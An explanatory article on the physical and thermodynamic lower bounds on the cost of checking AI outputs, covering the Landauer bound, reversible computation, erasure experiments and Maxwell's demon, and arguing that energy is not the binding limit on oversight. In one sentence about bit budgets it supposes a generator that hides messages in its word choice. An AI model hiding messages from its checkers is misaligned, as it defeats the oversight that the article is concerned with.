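# Physical and Thermodynamic Lower Bounds on the Cost of Checking AI Computation

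## What checking a computation involves and which costs can be bounded

Checking an AI computation means deciding whether to accept what an AI system has produced or done. Examples include a programmer testing a language model's code and a second model grading the first one's answers. Checking takes energy, memory and time because the checker, whether a person or a machine, is a physical system. Results from physics, information theory, complexity theory and statistics set lower limits on the resources that parts of this work require. Whether human oversight of AI must eventually reach a physical limit depends on how high those lower limits are and whether some other resource runs out first.

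The generator is the AI system that produces the output or runs the computation being checked. The checker is the person, program or model that decides whether to accept the result. The verdict is the checker's decision, which in the simplest case is one bit (accept or reject).

A generator can also supply a certificate, extra data that makes its output easier to check. Suppose the question is whether any assignment of true and false to 300 variables satisfies a long list of logical conditions. The answer "yes" is hard to check on its own, because the checker may have to search for such an assignment itself. If the generator includes a satisfying assignment, the checker only has to test each condition. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) defines the class NP as the problems for which a computer can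 verify a solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### A check in five steps

Any check, by a person or a machine, breaks down like this:

1. Reading: the checker takes in the output, and the certificate if there is one.
2. Storing: it holds what it has read in memory, at least long enough to work on it.
3. Computing: it works out whether the output passes.
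4. Reporting: it passes the verdict to whoever acts on it.
5. Clearing: it resets its memory for the next check.

The steps can overlap. A program that compares two long files reads a little, compares it and discards it before reading more. Separating the steps is still useful because different lower bounds apply to different steps. Clearing is easy to forget, but it affects the minimum energy. Wolpert and colleagues note that a single run of a computation whose every step can be undone may in principle use no energy, while a full cycle, in which the next input overwrites the last one, must use some.

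How much work a check takes depends on what the checker wants to know. Often the question is whether an answer is correct. Sometimes it is whether someone ran the computation they claim to have run. For example, a customer who pays for answers from a large model may want to know that the provider did not substitute a smaller one, and a correct answer does not prove this. A checker may also want to know whether a system behaves acceptably across many uses, most of which have not happened yet.

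A correct answer does not necessarily show how it was produced. Simas (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof*, gives the example of a row of n atoms, each with its spin up or down, and asks whether the number of up spins is odd. The answer is one bit, but proving that someone inspected every atom requires n retained records, because flipping any single spin would have changed the answer. Proving "the number is odd" therefore takes different resources from proving "I looked at all of them and the number is odd", even though both claims may rest on the same measurement.

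The known obstacles to checking behaviour across many uses are different. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews worst-case hardness results for verifying alignment, roughly the property that a system does what people intend. These results count against a general procedure that could certify any system in open-ended use, but some restricted systems may still be easy to verify. Similarly, Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but developers settle the question for particular programs in code reviews, as Markov (2014) points out in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.

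### The size of an answer in bits

Language models read and write text in tokens. For English, the rule of thumb that Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. (The usual unit for the computing itself is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication.)

The standard example here is an answer of 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, from a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Since 131,072 is 2¹⁷, 17 yes-or-no choices can identify any token, and the whole answer holds at most 17,000 bits, about two kilobytes. This vocabulary size is realistic. Shravan (2026) built a tokenizer of exactly this size in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) lists the same figure. The general-purpose models in Shravan's comparison range from 128,000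 entries for Llama 3.1 to 262,000 for Gemma 3. The exact size matters little, because doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per token.

The 17,000 bits are an upper limit, which an answer would reach only if every token were equally likely at every position. English is far more predictable than that. Entropy measures unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss of a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess. Multiplying entropy in bits by Boltzmann's constant and by ln 2 converts it to joules per kelvin, the unit of entropy in thermodynamics, so a statement about information can be turned into one about heat.

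Entropy also limits compression, because no lossless code can have an average length below it. This is Shannon's source coding theorem, which *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) restates. Compression results therefore give a rough idea of how much information an answer contains. *Know Your Limits* (2025) cites 0.85 bits per byte for Wikipedia text compressed with a transformer (the standard language model design), compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip. At four bytes per token, 0.85 bits per byte is 3.4 bits per token, or 3,400 bits for the standard answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives a compression ratio of about a tenth for language-model coding of familiar text, which is nearly the same figure.

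The ceiling of 17,000 bits is still useful because it holds for every generator that uses this vocabulary, including one whose text is nothing like Wikipedia or one that hides messages in its choice of words. A checker that allowed for only 3,400 bits would be assuming that the system it was checking behaved well.

What a text reveals matters more to a checker than the text itself. The right measure of this is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen, and an assistant calls out the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. A listener has one bit of uncertainty about the toss before the call and 0.47 bits after it, so the call and the toss share 0.53 bits of mutual information. Likewise, a one-bit verdict can carry at most one bit of information about whether an answer is right, and it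 carries less if the checker is unreliable.

### Floors in four units

A floor is a proven minimum cost that no design can go below under stated assumptions. Floors on checking come in four units.

Energy floors are measured in joules. The best known is the Landauer bound, the minimum heat released when one random bit is erased, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Floors on reading and communication are measured in bits, and they set the minimum a checker must read or exchange with a generator. Floors on computation are measured in steps, the elementary operations of an idealised computer. Floors on statistical evidence are measured in trials, the number of times someone must run a system to learn much about its failure rate; ten good answers, for example, are weak evidence about a fault that occurs once in a million runs.

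Converting any of these into another requires an assumption. Converting steps to joules, for instance, requires one about the machine that carries out the steps.

The best known method gives only an upper bound on the resources a task requires, because a more efficient method may exist. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies how many messages a human and an AI must exchange before their estimates of a shared objective agree to within ε, with probability above 1 − δ. For a single task with D possible states, Nayebi proves an upper bound by showing that some protocol needs only on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which is a minimum number of messages for every protocol in the model.

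The resources used in practice are a third quantity, and multiplying two large numbers illustrates all three. Any method has to read the digits, which sets a lower bound on the time needed. According to Markov, the best known algorithms are only slightly slower than that, but below about 1,000 bits, simpler and theoretically worse algorithms run faster. This time bound is tight, meaning that real methods come close to it, but the lower bound on energy is extremely loose. Wolpert and colleagues put the Landauer bound orders of magnitude below what real computers use, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on that scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

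A limit's stated assumptions deserve as much attention as its value. Markov's example is the diffraction limit in optics, which seemed to rule out printing 65-nanometre features on chips with 193-nanometre light. Chipmakers later used the same light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right. The limit applied only to masks that look like the picture they are meant to print. Markov also stresses that many limits in complexity theory have the further weakness of resting on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

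Even a tight lower bound may make no difference if a checker reaches some other limit first. That limit is the binding one, and relaxing any other would not allow more checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and labour, gives a small example in which machines can handle 20% of the checking at any volume and people have time for half of the remainder, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles, people get through only a quarter of the remainder, and the checked share drops to 40%. More human time would raise that share, as would a way to let machines do a larger share of the checking, but a more efficient computer would not.

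Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy is moving into this position, with "human verification bandwidth" as the binding constraint. *NOVA* (2026) concludes that when verifying a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of automated discovery depends mainly on the speed of verification. Both results come from models, and neither involves a physical lower bound.

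### The argument in premises

The case for a physical limit on oversight goes as follows:

1. Checking is a physical process.
2. Physical information processing has a minimum cost per bit.
3. AI output grows without limit.
4. Therefore the oversight of AI meets a physical floor.

The closest published version is Simas's, though it concerns proof in general rather than AI specifically. Let B be a finite energy budget, ε the minimum energy needed for each record that a verifier must retain, and R(n) the number of records needed for a problem of size n. If ε is above zero and R(n) grows without bound, then at some size εR(n) exceeds B, and the verifier no longer has enough energy for a proof. Simas rightly calls the inequality elementary arithmetic, so the conclusion depends on whether the assumptions about B, ε and R(n) hold.

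The growth rate of R(n) matters a great deal. By Simas's figures, a megawatt of power for a year would supply enough energy for about 10³⁴ records at the Landauer bound. A proof that needs 1,000 records is far below that limit, but one that needs a separate record for every combination of n yes-or-no inputs needs 2ⁿ records and exceeds the limit at n = 114.

Simas also holds the budget fixed while the problem grows. With AI, both can grow, since the power stations that let AI models write more could also run more checkers. The conclusion therefore follows only if the cost of checking grows faster than the budget for it.

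Recent data support premise 3 up to a point. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's programming interface rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, a pace that would almost quadruple it in a year. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) puts AI use in China above 140 trillion tokens a day. Such figures include text that models read as well as write, and "without limit" is an extrapolation from them. At 17 bits each, 140 trillion tokens come to at most 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 300 terabytes.

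Lower bounds on bits and trials matter to this premise because they determine whether a checker must take in more as output grows. If a checker needs only a small part of each output, or if the number of trials depends on how rare failures are and hardly at all on how much the system writes, output could grow much faster than the work of checking it.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it leaves open how much physical processing a check contains. Floors in steps bear on that.

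Lower bounds on energy use are relevant to premise 2. *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) makes the strong claim that a system that dissipates power P for a time t at temperature T can process at most Pt/(kT ln 2) bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Landauer's principle is narrower. It sets a minimum energy dissipation only for logically irreversible operations, of which erasing a bit is the standard example. Some of what a checker does to a bit, such as copying it into blank memory, is not obviously irreversible.

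## The energy cost of erasing information, and how a check can avoid it

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for losing information. An operation loses information when its output does not determine its input, and physicists call this logically irreversible. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because a 1 afterwards means there was a 0 before. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Resetting a bit to 0 loses all information about its earlier value, because the result is always 0.

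### Deriving the Landauer bound

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the bound for a memory made of one particle that can sit in either of two wells, the left representing 0 and the right 1.

If the particle is equally likely to be in either well, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2. A reset forces the particle into the left well wherever it started, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it by absorbing heat Q at temperature T, which adds entropy Q/T. Q must therefore be at least kT ln 2, which is the Landauer bound.

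The argument assumes very little about the memory, so it applies to transistors and neurons as well as particles in wells. It does assume that 0 and 1 were equally likely. For a bit that is 1 nine times in ten, like the bent coin, the minimum falls to 0.47 kT ln 2.

The same reasoning works for any computation. Let H(in) be the entropy in bits of everything in the machine's memory at the start, and H(out) the entropy at the end. Then

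Q ≥ kT ln 2 × (H(in) − H(out)).

*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017) calls this the generalized Landauer bound and notes that earlier derivations worked only for processes like erasure, whose output does not depend on the input. Later work extended the result to arbitrary computations, including ones with random outputs. For an AND gate with two random input bits, H(in) is 2 bits. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so H(out) is 0.81 bits, and a gate that keeps only its output must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

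By this formula, the minimum heat of a check depends on what stays in memory. Take the standard answer of 1,000 tokens and treat its 17,000 bits as random. A check that leaves a one-bit verdict in an otherwise blank memory reduces the entropy by at least 16,999 bits. If the check instead keeps the intact answer alongside the verdict, the verdict adds no entropy because the answer determines it. The entropy therefore stays at 17,000 bits, and the minimum heat is zero.

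### Testing the bound with a bead in water

Landauer published the principle in 1961, and critics repeatedly questioned whether it was valid or useful. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. They built the two-well memory out of a glass bead, two micrometres across, floating in water.

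A laser held the bead. The beam switched between two points 1.45 micrometres apart 10,000 times a second, which gave the bead two places to rest. The laser's power set the height of the barrier between them. At 48 milliwatts the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would typically have taken about 3,000 seconds to jump across by itself. At 15 milliwatts the barrier was 2.2 kT high and jumps were common.

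To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier over one second and then pushed the bead towards the chosen well by moving the whole cell of water, which dragged the bead along. They increased the push steadily over a time τ, which they varied up to about 40 seconds, then stopped pushing and raised the barrier again. A camera tracked the bead 502 times a second, and they used the force and the bead's movement to calculate the heat released. They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles, combining runs in which the bead had to change wells with runs in which it was already in the right one.

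Slower erasure released less heat, and the average levelled off at the Landauer bound. In the 2015 paper, Bérut and colleagues fitted the data with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/τ. The constant was 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT, with error bars of 0.15 kT on each measurement. By their fit, a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT, roughly twice the minimum. The bound applies to the average, so some individual runs released less heat than the bound, and a few even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead in the right direction.

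The experiment had two weaknesses. First, it never erased the bit completely, and the bead ended up in the chosen well at most about 95% of the time. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, attributes this to incomplete control over the shape of the wells. These failures matter because the bound is much lower for unreliable erasure, only 0.19 kT at 80% success. The researchers averaged over the successful runs to account for this, which is an approximation. Second, they left out the heat from raising and lowering the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the bound.

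There is now little doubt about the result, despite these two weaknesses. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) repeated the erasure with a different kind of trap, in which a feedback system creates the wells, and confirmed the bound more precisely. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment on the opposite case, which is at least as interesting for a checker. Researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing any known information, and the energy dissipated could be much less than kT ln 2.

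### Compute, copy, run backwards

An ordinary checker constantly erases information. It tests one condition, records the result, and overwrites its working memory to test the next. It could keep everything instead, but as Landauer pointed out, this only postpones the erasure, because the memory must be cleared before it can be reused.

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Charles Bennett showed how to avoid the energy cost of erasing the scratch data that a computation leaves behind. Although this data may look random, the machine produced it from the input by known steps, and can reverse those steps to return the scratch memory to blank. Running backwards also undoes the result, so the machine first copies the result somewhere else.

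As a small example of the method, suppose a checker must determine whether the message 1011 contains an odd number of 1s. It has four blank scratch cells and one blank cell for the verdict. Each scratch cell will record whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0).

| Stage | Message | Scratch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1011 | 0000 | 0 |
| Compute | 1011 | 1101 | 0 |
| Copy the last scratch cell | 1011 | 1101 | 1 |
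| Run backwards | 1011 | 0000 | 1 |

The checker uses only one operation, which flips a cell if another cell holds a 1. To fill a scratch cell, it applies the operation twice, once with the previous scratch cell and once with the next message bit. To copy the last scratch cell, it flips a blank cell if the last scratch cell holds a 1, which makes the two equal and loses no information. Repeating the flips that filled the scratch cells undoes them, so the checker can then clear those cells from right to left without erasing any information.

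At the end, the verdict is the only new record, even for a message of a million bits. The check would need a million scratch cells, but it would return them all to blank.

Bennett used Turing machines, the standard idealised computers, to prove that the method works for any deterministic computation. The reversible version takes about twice as many steps as the original and needs memory for one history record per step. The method also works for a checker that makes random choices, such as a language model that samples its words, if the random numbers are treated as part of the input and kept in memory until the backward run ends.

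The answer being checked also needs somewhere to go. Often the user wants to keep it, in which case clearing it is not part of the check. If the checker worked from its own copy while the original still exists, it can clear the copy for free, since undoing a copy is as reversible as making one. If nobody wants the answer and no other copy exists, someone has to erase it. (Even this has an exception. A generator that ran reversibly, with its prompt and random numbers still in memory, could run backwards and remove the answer itself.)

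For the standard answer, the numbers at 300 K are:

- Erasing all 17,000 bits, treated as random, releases at least 17,000 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹, or about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.
- A reversible check releases nothing at the minimum until someone resets the verdict cell, which then takes about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The second figure stays the same if the answer is a thousand times longer or the check takes a thousand times as many steps. A checker that produced 10¹⁵ one-bit scratch results and reset each one separately would have to release about 3 microjoules of heat, and every extra step would add to that.

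Erasing a verdict can also take less than kT ln 2 of energy on average. If a checker rejects one answer in a hundred, a list of 1,000 verdicts contains about 81 bits of information, and a reversible program could compress it to roughly that length before the list is erased.

So premise 2 of the argument for a physical limit, that processing information takes a minimum amount of energy per bit, is false as stated, because the minimum applies only to bits erased. The same correction applies to the limit of Pt/(kT ln 2) bits in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, which is a limit on how many random bits a system can erase. Bennett's method lets the system process many more.

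Even without Bennett's method, the minimum energy needed to erase a whole day of China's reported AI traffic is only about 7 microjoules, at 17 random bits per token.

### The extra time and memory

Doubling the number of steps is a modest overhead, but storing one history record per step takes a lot of memory in a long check. In 1989 Bennett published a version that needs far less. According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), if the original computation takes time T and memory S, the reversible one takes time on the order of T^(1+ε), where ε can be any small positive number, and memory on the order of S log T.

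The method divides the computation into segments and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the machine's complete state, at the end of each one. The machine runs a group of k segments forward, then undoes the first k − 1 checkpoints so that only the last remains. This takes 2k − 1 moves, where each move runs one segment forward or backward. The machine then treats the group as a single larger segment and repeats the procedure with k such groups at the next level up. With h levels, it covers kʰ segments in (2k − 1)ʰ moves and never holds more than h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints.

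For a check of about a million segments (2²⁰), different choices of k give:

| Segments per group (k) | Levels (h) | Most checkpoints held at once | Moves per original segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,047 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 125 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 3,325 |

Larger groups bring the running time closer to that of the original but use more memory. The small ε in Bennett's formula comes from this reduction in running time. Li and Vitányi proved in 1996 that no schedule of this kind can use less memory than the one in the bottom row.

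Williams (2000), in *Space-Efficient Reversible Simulations*, describes a method by Lange, McKenzie and Tapp that saves even more memory. It uses only a constant factor more memory than the original computation, but it can take exponentially long. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* gives a range of compromises between this method and Bennett's, and leaves open whether any method can nearly match the original computation in both time and memory.

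The trade in the third row of the table looks the most relevant to checking AI outputs. Taking 15 times as long to run would make the computing much more expensive, but it would not raise the minimum energy needed for erasure. The borrowed memory does not raise that minimum either, because all of it is returned blank.

### What the eraser already has

In the example, the message determines the scratch data, 1101, so erasing it need not take the 4 kT ln 2 of energy that erasing four random bits would.

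*The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (Faist, Dupuis and colleagues, 2012) extends this to a general rule that the minimum work for a computation depends on the entropy of the discarded information, given the output that remains. If the output includes the message, the scratch has zero entropy, so the minimum work is zero. If only the verdict remains, the discarded message still has about three bits of entropy, because the verdict reveals about one of its four bits.

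*The Free Energy of a General Computation* (2019) makes a similar claim about individual strings, based on an idea that goes back to the physicist Wojciech Zurek in 1989. On this account, the energy needed to erase a string is proportional to the length of its best compression, given everything the erasing device has stored. The first million digits of pi take little energy to erase because a short program generates them. If the standard answer compresses to 3,400 bits, as ordinary English would, the minimum energy for erasing it falls to about 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

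To get this saving, the eraser must use the pattern. A circuit that resets each cell separately, as if its contents were random, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per cell even if the cells follow a pattern. Finding the pattern can also be hard, and no program can find the shortest description of every string. Bennett's method avoids this difficulty because the checker has just carried out the steps that link the scratch to the answer, so it only needs to reverse them.

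### Do proofs need permanent records?

Simas accepts that a reversible machine can compute an answer and clear its scratch memory, but objects that the answer alone is not a proof. Once the checker has run backwards to clear that memory, nobody else can inspect the grounds for its verdict.

In the parity example, Simas therefore assigns an energy of at least kT ln 2 to the one-bit answer and n kT ln 2 to a proof that someone inspected all n atoms. This energy per record is the ε in the inequality εR(n) > B, and the case for a physical limit depends on it.

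Requiring records is reasonable if a third party must be able to audit the check later. Assigning an energy requirement to each record is harder to justify, because copying into blank memory is logically reversible.

Suppose the atoms' spins are random, so that they have n bits of entropy, and the auditor has n blank cells. Copying each spin into a cell leaves the atoms and cells perfectly matched, so together they still have n bits of entropy. Because the total has not fallen, the minimum heat for making the records is zero.

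If the auditor's cells instead start in unknown states, copying overwrites old data. The entropy of the cells falls from 2n bits to n, so at least n kT ln 2 has to leave as heat. As Bérut and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper, the common statement that writing a bit takes kT ln 2 of energy is correct for a cell in an unknown state, because writing to it is a reset.

Blanking the memory is therefore the step that requires energy. It can happen before the first use or after the last, but an auditor who reuses the same memory spends this energy only once per round. Simas nearly concedes this, describing a recording device that starts "in a prepared standard state" and saying that the operation "is not strict erasure in Landauer's original sense".

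Simas has a fallback, which is that the theorem needs only some positive ε, and that the energy for stabilising or refreshing a record would do as well as the Landauer bound. Any particular machine probably does have a positive cost per record, and for that machine the theorem holds. But to rule out every possible machine, there has to be a single minimum that none can go below, and for the act of copying, the Landauer bound does not supply one. (Keeping records stable for a long time is a separate matter.)

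A weaker version of Simas's claim holds, because keeping an audit trail uses up blank memory. A reversible check returns its scratch memory to a blank state, but an audit trail fills memory for as long as it is kept. *The Free Energy of a General Computation* notes that erased strings have a work value, meaning that a machine can extract energy by letting blank cells become random. An auditor who keeps n unpredictable records forever uses up n blank cells, and making replacements from cells in unknown states takes at least n kT ln 2 of energy. The minimum is lower if the records are predictable. For example, when 99 atoms in 100 are known to point up, n records hold only about 0.08n bits of entropy.

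Even if we accept Simas's full energy requirement, keeping one record for each of the standard answer's 17,000 bits would take at least 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. A more demanding auditor might want a 32-bit record of every arithmetic operation behind the answer. For 10¹⁵ operations, this would come to 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits and a minimum of about 0.1 millijoules. The records for that one answer would also fill four petabytes, so storage would limit the auditor long before the Landauer bound mattered.

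Simas's proof with 2¹¹⁴ records, whose minimum energy exceeds a megawatt-year, is similar. An auditor making 10¹⁸ records a second would need only about 3 milliwatts at that minimum, but would take more than 600 million years to finish.

The number of records also depends on what the auditor wants to prove. Simas lists several cases in which it grows slowly or not at all. Showing that one entry belongs to a table of n entries takes on the order of log n records, given a suitable cryptographic commitment to the table. Some randomised tests need a fixed number of records at a fixed level of confidence, however large the object. R(n) is bounded for these tests, and Simas agrees that the theorem does not apply to them.

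So I don't think the theorem is an important limit on AI oversight, though the distinction behind it is useful. A regulator can get a verdict while keeping almost no permanent record, and needs more storage only if they want to reconstruct every step later.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Bennett's method needs hardware that wastes very little energy on reversible steps, and this barely exists.

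Even designing such a machine is difficult. In *What would it take to build a thermodynamically reversible Universal Turing machine?*, Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2021) designed a general-purpose computer made of molecules and driven at each step by chemical fuels. They point out that, in principle, even a logically irreversible operation can run without wasting energy if the designer knows how likely each input is and tunes the machine to match. The designer of a general-purpose computer would need to know the distribution of its internal states at every step, which amounts to knowing the results of the computations beforehand. Their machine therefore has to be logically reversible, and it records each step on a memory tape.

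The design by Brittain and colleagues also needs an external driver, and driving the machine uses energy. Driving many computations at once spreads that energy across them. This works badly if a few computations run much longer than the rest, since the driver has to keep running for them alone. Checks on AI outputs might be a fairly easy case, because a typical language model does a similar amount of arithmetic for each token, and an operator could group answers of similar length. Even so, Brittain and colleagues say their design is far more complex than anything anyone can currently build.

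Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, studied machines with limited memory and a fixed clock speed. On these machines, reversible steps also waste some energy, so avoiding an erasure may take so many extra steps that erasing would have used less energy. The paper gives the lowest-energy schedule for a computation that passes through a sequence of states, each depending only on the one before. That schedule depends on λ, the ratio of the energy for erasing a checkpoint to the energy for one reversible move.

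If λ is below 1, the machine should erase every old checkpoint immediately, and extra memory saves no energy. If λ is above 1, the best schedule for a long computation is to run a block of steps reversibly, erase one checkpoint, and repeat. For example, with λ = 8 and room for four checkpoints, the best block is four steps long. It takes nine reversible moves at 1 unit of energy each and one erasure at 8 units, for a total of 17 units, or 4.25 per step. Erasing every checkpoint would take 9 units per step.

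Thumann and Soloveichik found that, with room for eight checkpoints and λ = 5, the schedule with the fewest erasures can use more energy than the one that erases everything.

Their result also shows that the erasure minimum is independent of a check's length only if the machine has enough checkpoints. With S checkpoints, a computation can finish cleanly without any erasure only if it has at most 2^(S−1) steps. In a longer computation, the machine must erase one checkpoint every 2^(S−2) steps on average, even with an arbitrarily slow clock. Each extra checkpoint doubles the number of steps possible without erasure, so 41 checkpoints are enough for about a trillion steps. But each doubling nearly triples the number of moves, and the model leaves out the energy needed for clocking and for moving and storing data.

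The chips built so far are at an earlier stage. The London company Vaire Computing reported in September 2025 that its first test chip, Ice River, had recovered energy in two simple circuits, an array of capacitors and a shift register (a row of cells that passes bits along). The company did not demonstrate computation with reversible logic gates. It plans a processor for running AI models in 2027.

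## The energy cost of measuring an AI's output

A reversible check can avoid nearly all erasure, but the checker still has to measure the generator's output. If measurement itself takes energy, Bennett's reversible method does not reduce that energy. Physicists argued for decades about whether measurement must take energy, mostly through a thought experiment about a gas.

### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

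In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell wrote to a fellow physicist about an imaginary being at a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. The being lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber warms up and the other cools down without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon to an engine with one molecule and one bit of information:

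1. A box holds a single molecule and exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
3. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in.
4. The molecule slowly pushes the partition to the far end of the empty half, and the demon uses the push to lift a weight.

The box is now back in its original state. The pressure of a one-molecule gas in a volume V is kT/V, and integrating this as the volume doubles gives kT ln 2 of work, all of it from the heat of the surroundings. The demon needs step 3 to know which side to attach the weight to. If nothing else in the cycle takes energy, the engine can turn heat into work forever.

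Szilard concluded that something in the cycle must make up the difference, but accounts disagree about whether he identified it. *Information Thermodynamics* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2012) says he attributed it to the measurement. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) says he left open whether it came from measuring, storing the result, moving the partition or erasing the record.

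In 1951 Léon Brillouin analysed one way of measuring the molecule's position and found that it took more than kT ln 2 of work. His result didn't rule out methods that take less, and in 1982 Bennett described a memory that could record the position without any work. Bennett argued that the demon has to do work later, when it runs out of blank memory and must erase its old records.

Bennett's answer became the standard one, but the philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that it is circular, because it defends the second law with Landauer's principle, which itself rests on that law. Bennett accepted this but still held that the principle explains why real devices fail to break the law. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) returns to the older view that the entropy cost comes from measurement.

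The circularity matters little here, because an engineer designing a checker can assume the second law. The engineer does need to know which step dissipates energy, because a reversible check avoids only the erasure step.

### One bound for measuring and erasing together

Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that Brillouin and Bennett could each be right about some memories. In the paper's model, a memory starts in a blank state, interacts with a system, and ends up in one of several states that represent the possible outcomes. Erasure later returns the memory to the blank state without involving the system again.

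Their results use these quantities:

- W_meas and W_eras are the average work done on the memory during measurement and erasure.
- k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings.
- H is the entropy of the recorded outcomes.
- I is the mutual information between the system and the record.
- ΔF is the average change in the memory's free energy during the measurement. Free energy is the energy a system at a fixed temperature can supply as work.

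H and I are in nats here, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The three inequalities are:

W_meas ≥ −kT(H − I) + ΔF

W_eras ≥ kTH − ΔF

W_meas + W_eras ≥ kTI

If the measurement makes no errors, I equals H. If all the memory's states also have the same free energy, ΔF is zero. The minimum for measuring is then zero and the minimum for erasing is kTH, as Bennett argued.

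Errors change how the minimum work is divided between measurement and erasure. In the earlier example of an assistant who calls a coin toss wrongly one time in ten, H is 0.693 and I is 0.368. With ΔF at zero, the minimum work for the measurement is −0.325 kT, so the memory could supply a little work while recording the call. This is possible because the errors put random data into blank memory, a process that can yield work. Erasing the record still takes at least 0.693 kT, so the two steps together take at least 0.368 kT.

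This total is just enough to satisfy the second law. In their 2012 review, Sagawa and Ueda show that a demon with I nats of information can extract at most kTI of extra work, so measuring and erasing use at least as much work as the demon gains.

#### Moving the cost between the two steps

Sagawa and Ueda illustrate the inequalities with a memory made of a single particle in a box with a movable partition. The left part, a fraction t of the volume, stands for 0, and the right part, the remaining 1 − t, stands for 1. The blank state is 0, and both outcomes are equally likely.

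With t = 1/2, measuring takes no work on average. If the outcome is 0, the memory stays as it is. If the outcome is 1, the left half expands to fill the box, which supplies 0.693 kT of work, and the operator then uses the same amount to compress the particle into the right half. To erase the record, the operator removes the partition and compresses the particle into the left half, which takes another 0.693 kT.

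With t = 4/5, an outcome of 1 takes more energy. The expansion supplies 0.223 kT, while squeezing the particle into the small right-hand part takes 1.609 kT, for a net 1.386 kT. An outcome of 0 still takes no energy, so the average is 0.693 kT.

Erasing the record now takes three steps:

1. The operator moves the partition to the middle. This takes 0.470 kT if the particle is on the left and supplies 0.916 kT if it is on the right, so on average it supplies 0.223 kT.
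2. The operator removes the partition, which takes no work.
3. The operator compresses the particle into the left four-fifths of the box, which takes 0.223 kT.

The total for erasing is zero. The same formulas cover other positions of the partition, including one that makes the blank state the smaller part:

| Fraction of the box for 0 (t) | Measuring (kT) | Erasing (kT) | Sum (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
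| 1/5 | −0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4/5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

A designer can therefore choose which step takes the work, but the sum never falls below kTI.

Erasure can require no work at t = 4/5 because the particle ends up with more room. The record loses 0.693 k of entropy, and the particle's position gains the same amount on average. The usual derivation of the Landauer bound does not account for this gain because it treats the memory's two states as identical except for their labels.

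*Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential* (2016) reports an experiment that showed the effect in a memory with one well larger than the other. For slow erasure into the larger well, the average work levelled off at 0.25 ± 0.07 kT, below 0.693 kT.

The inequalities hold rigorously for classical memories, but Sagawa and Ueda needed an extra assumption for quantum ones. Tajima (2013) removed this assumption in *Minimal energy cost of thermodynamic information processes only with entanglement transfer* and obtained tighter bounds, using a measure of quantum entanglement instead of mutual information.

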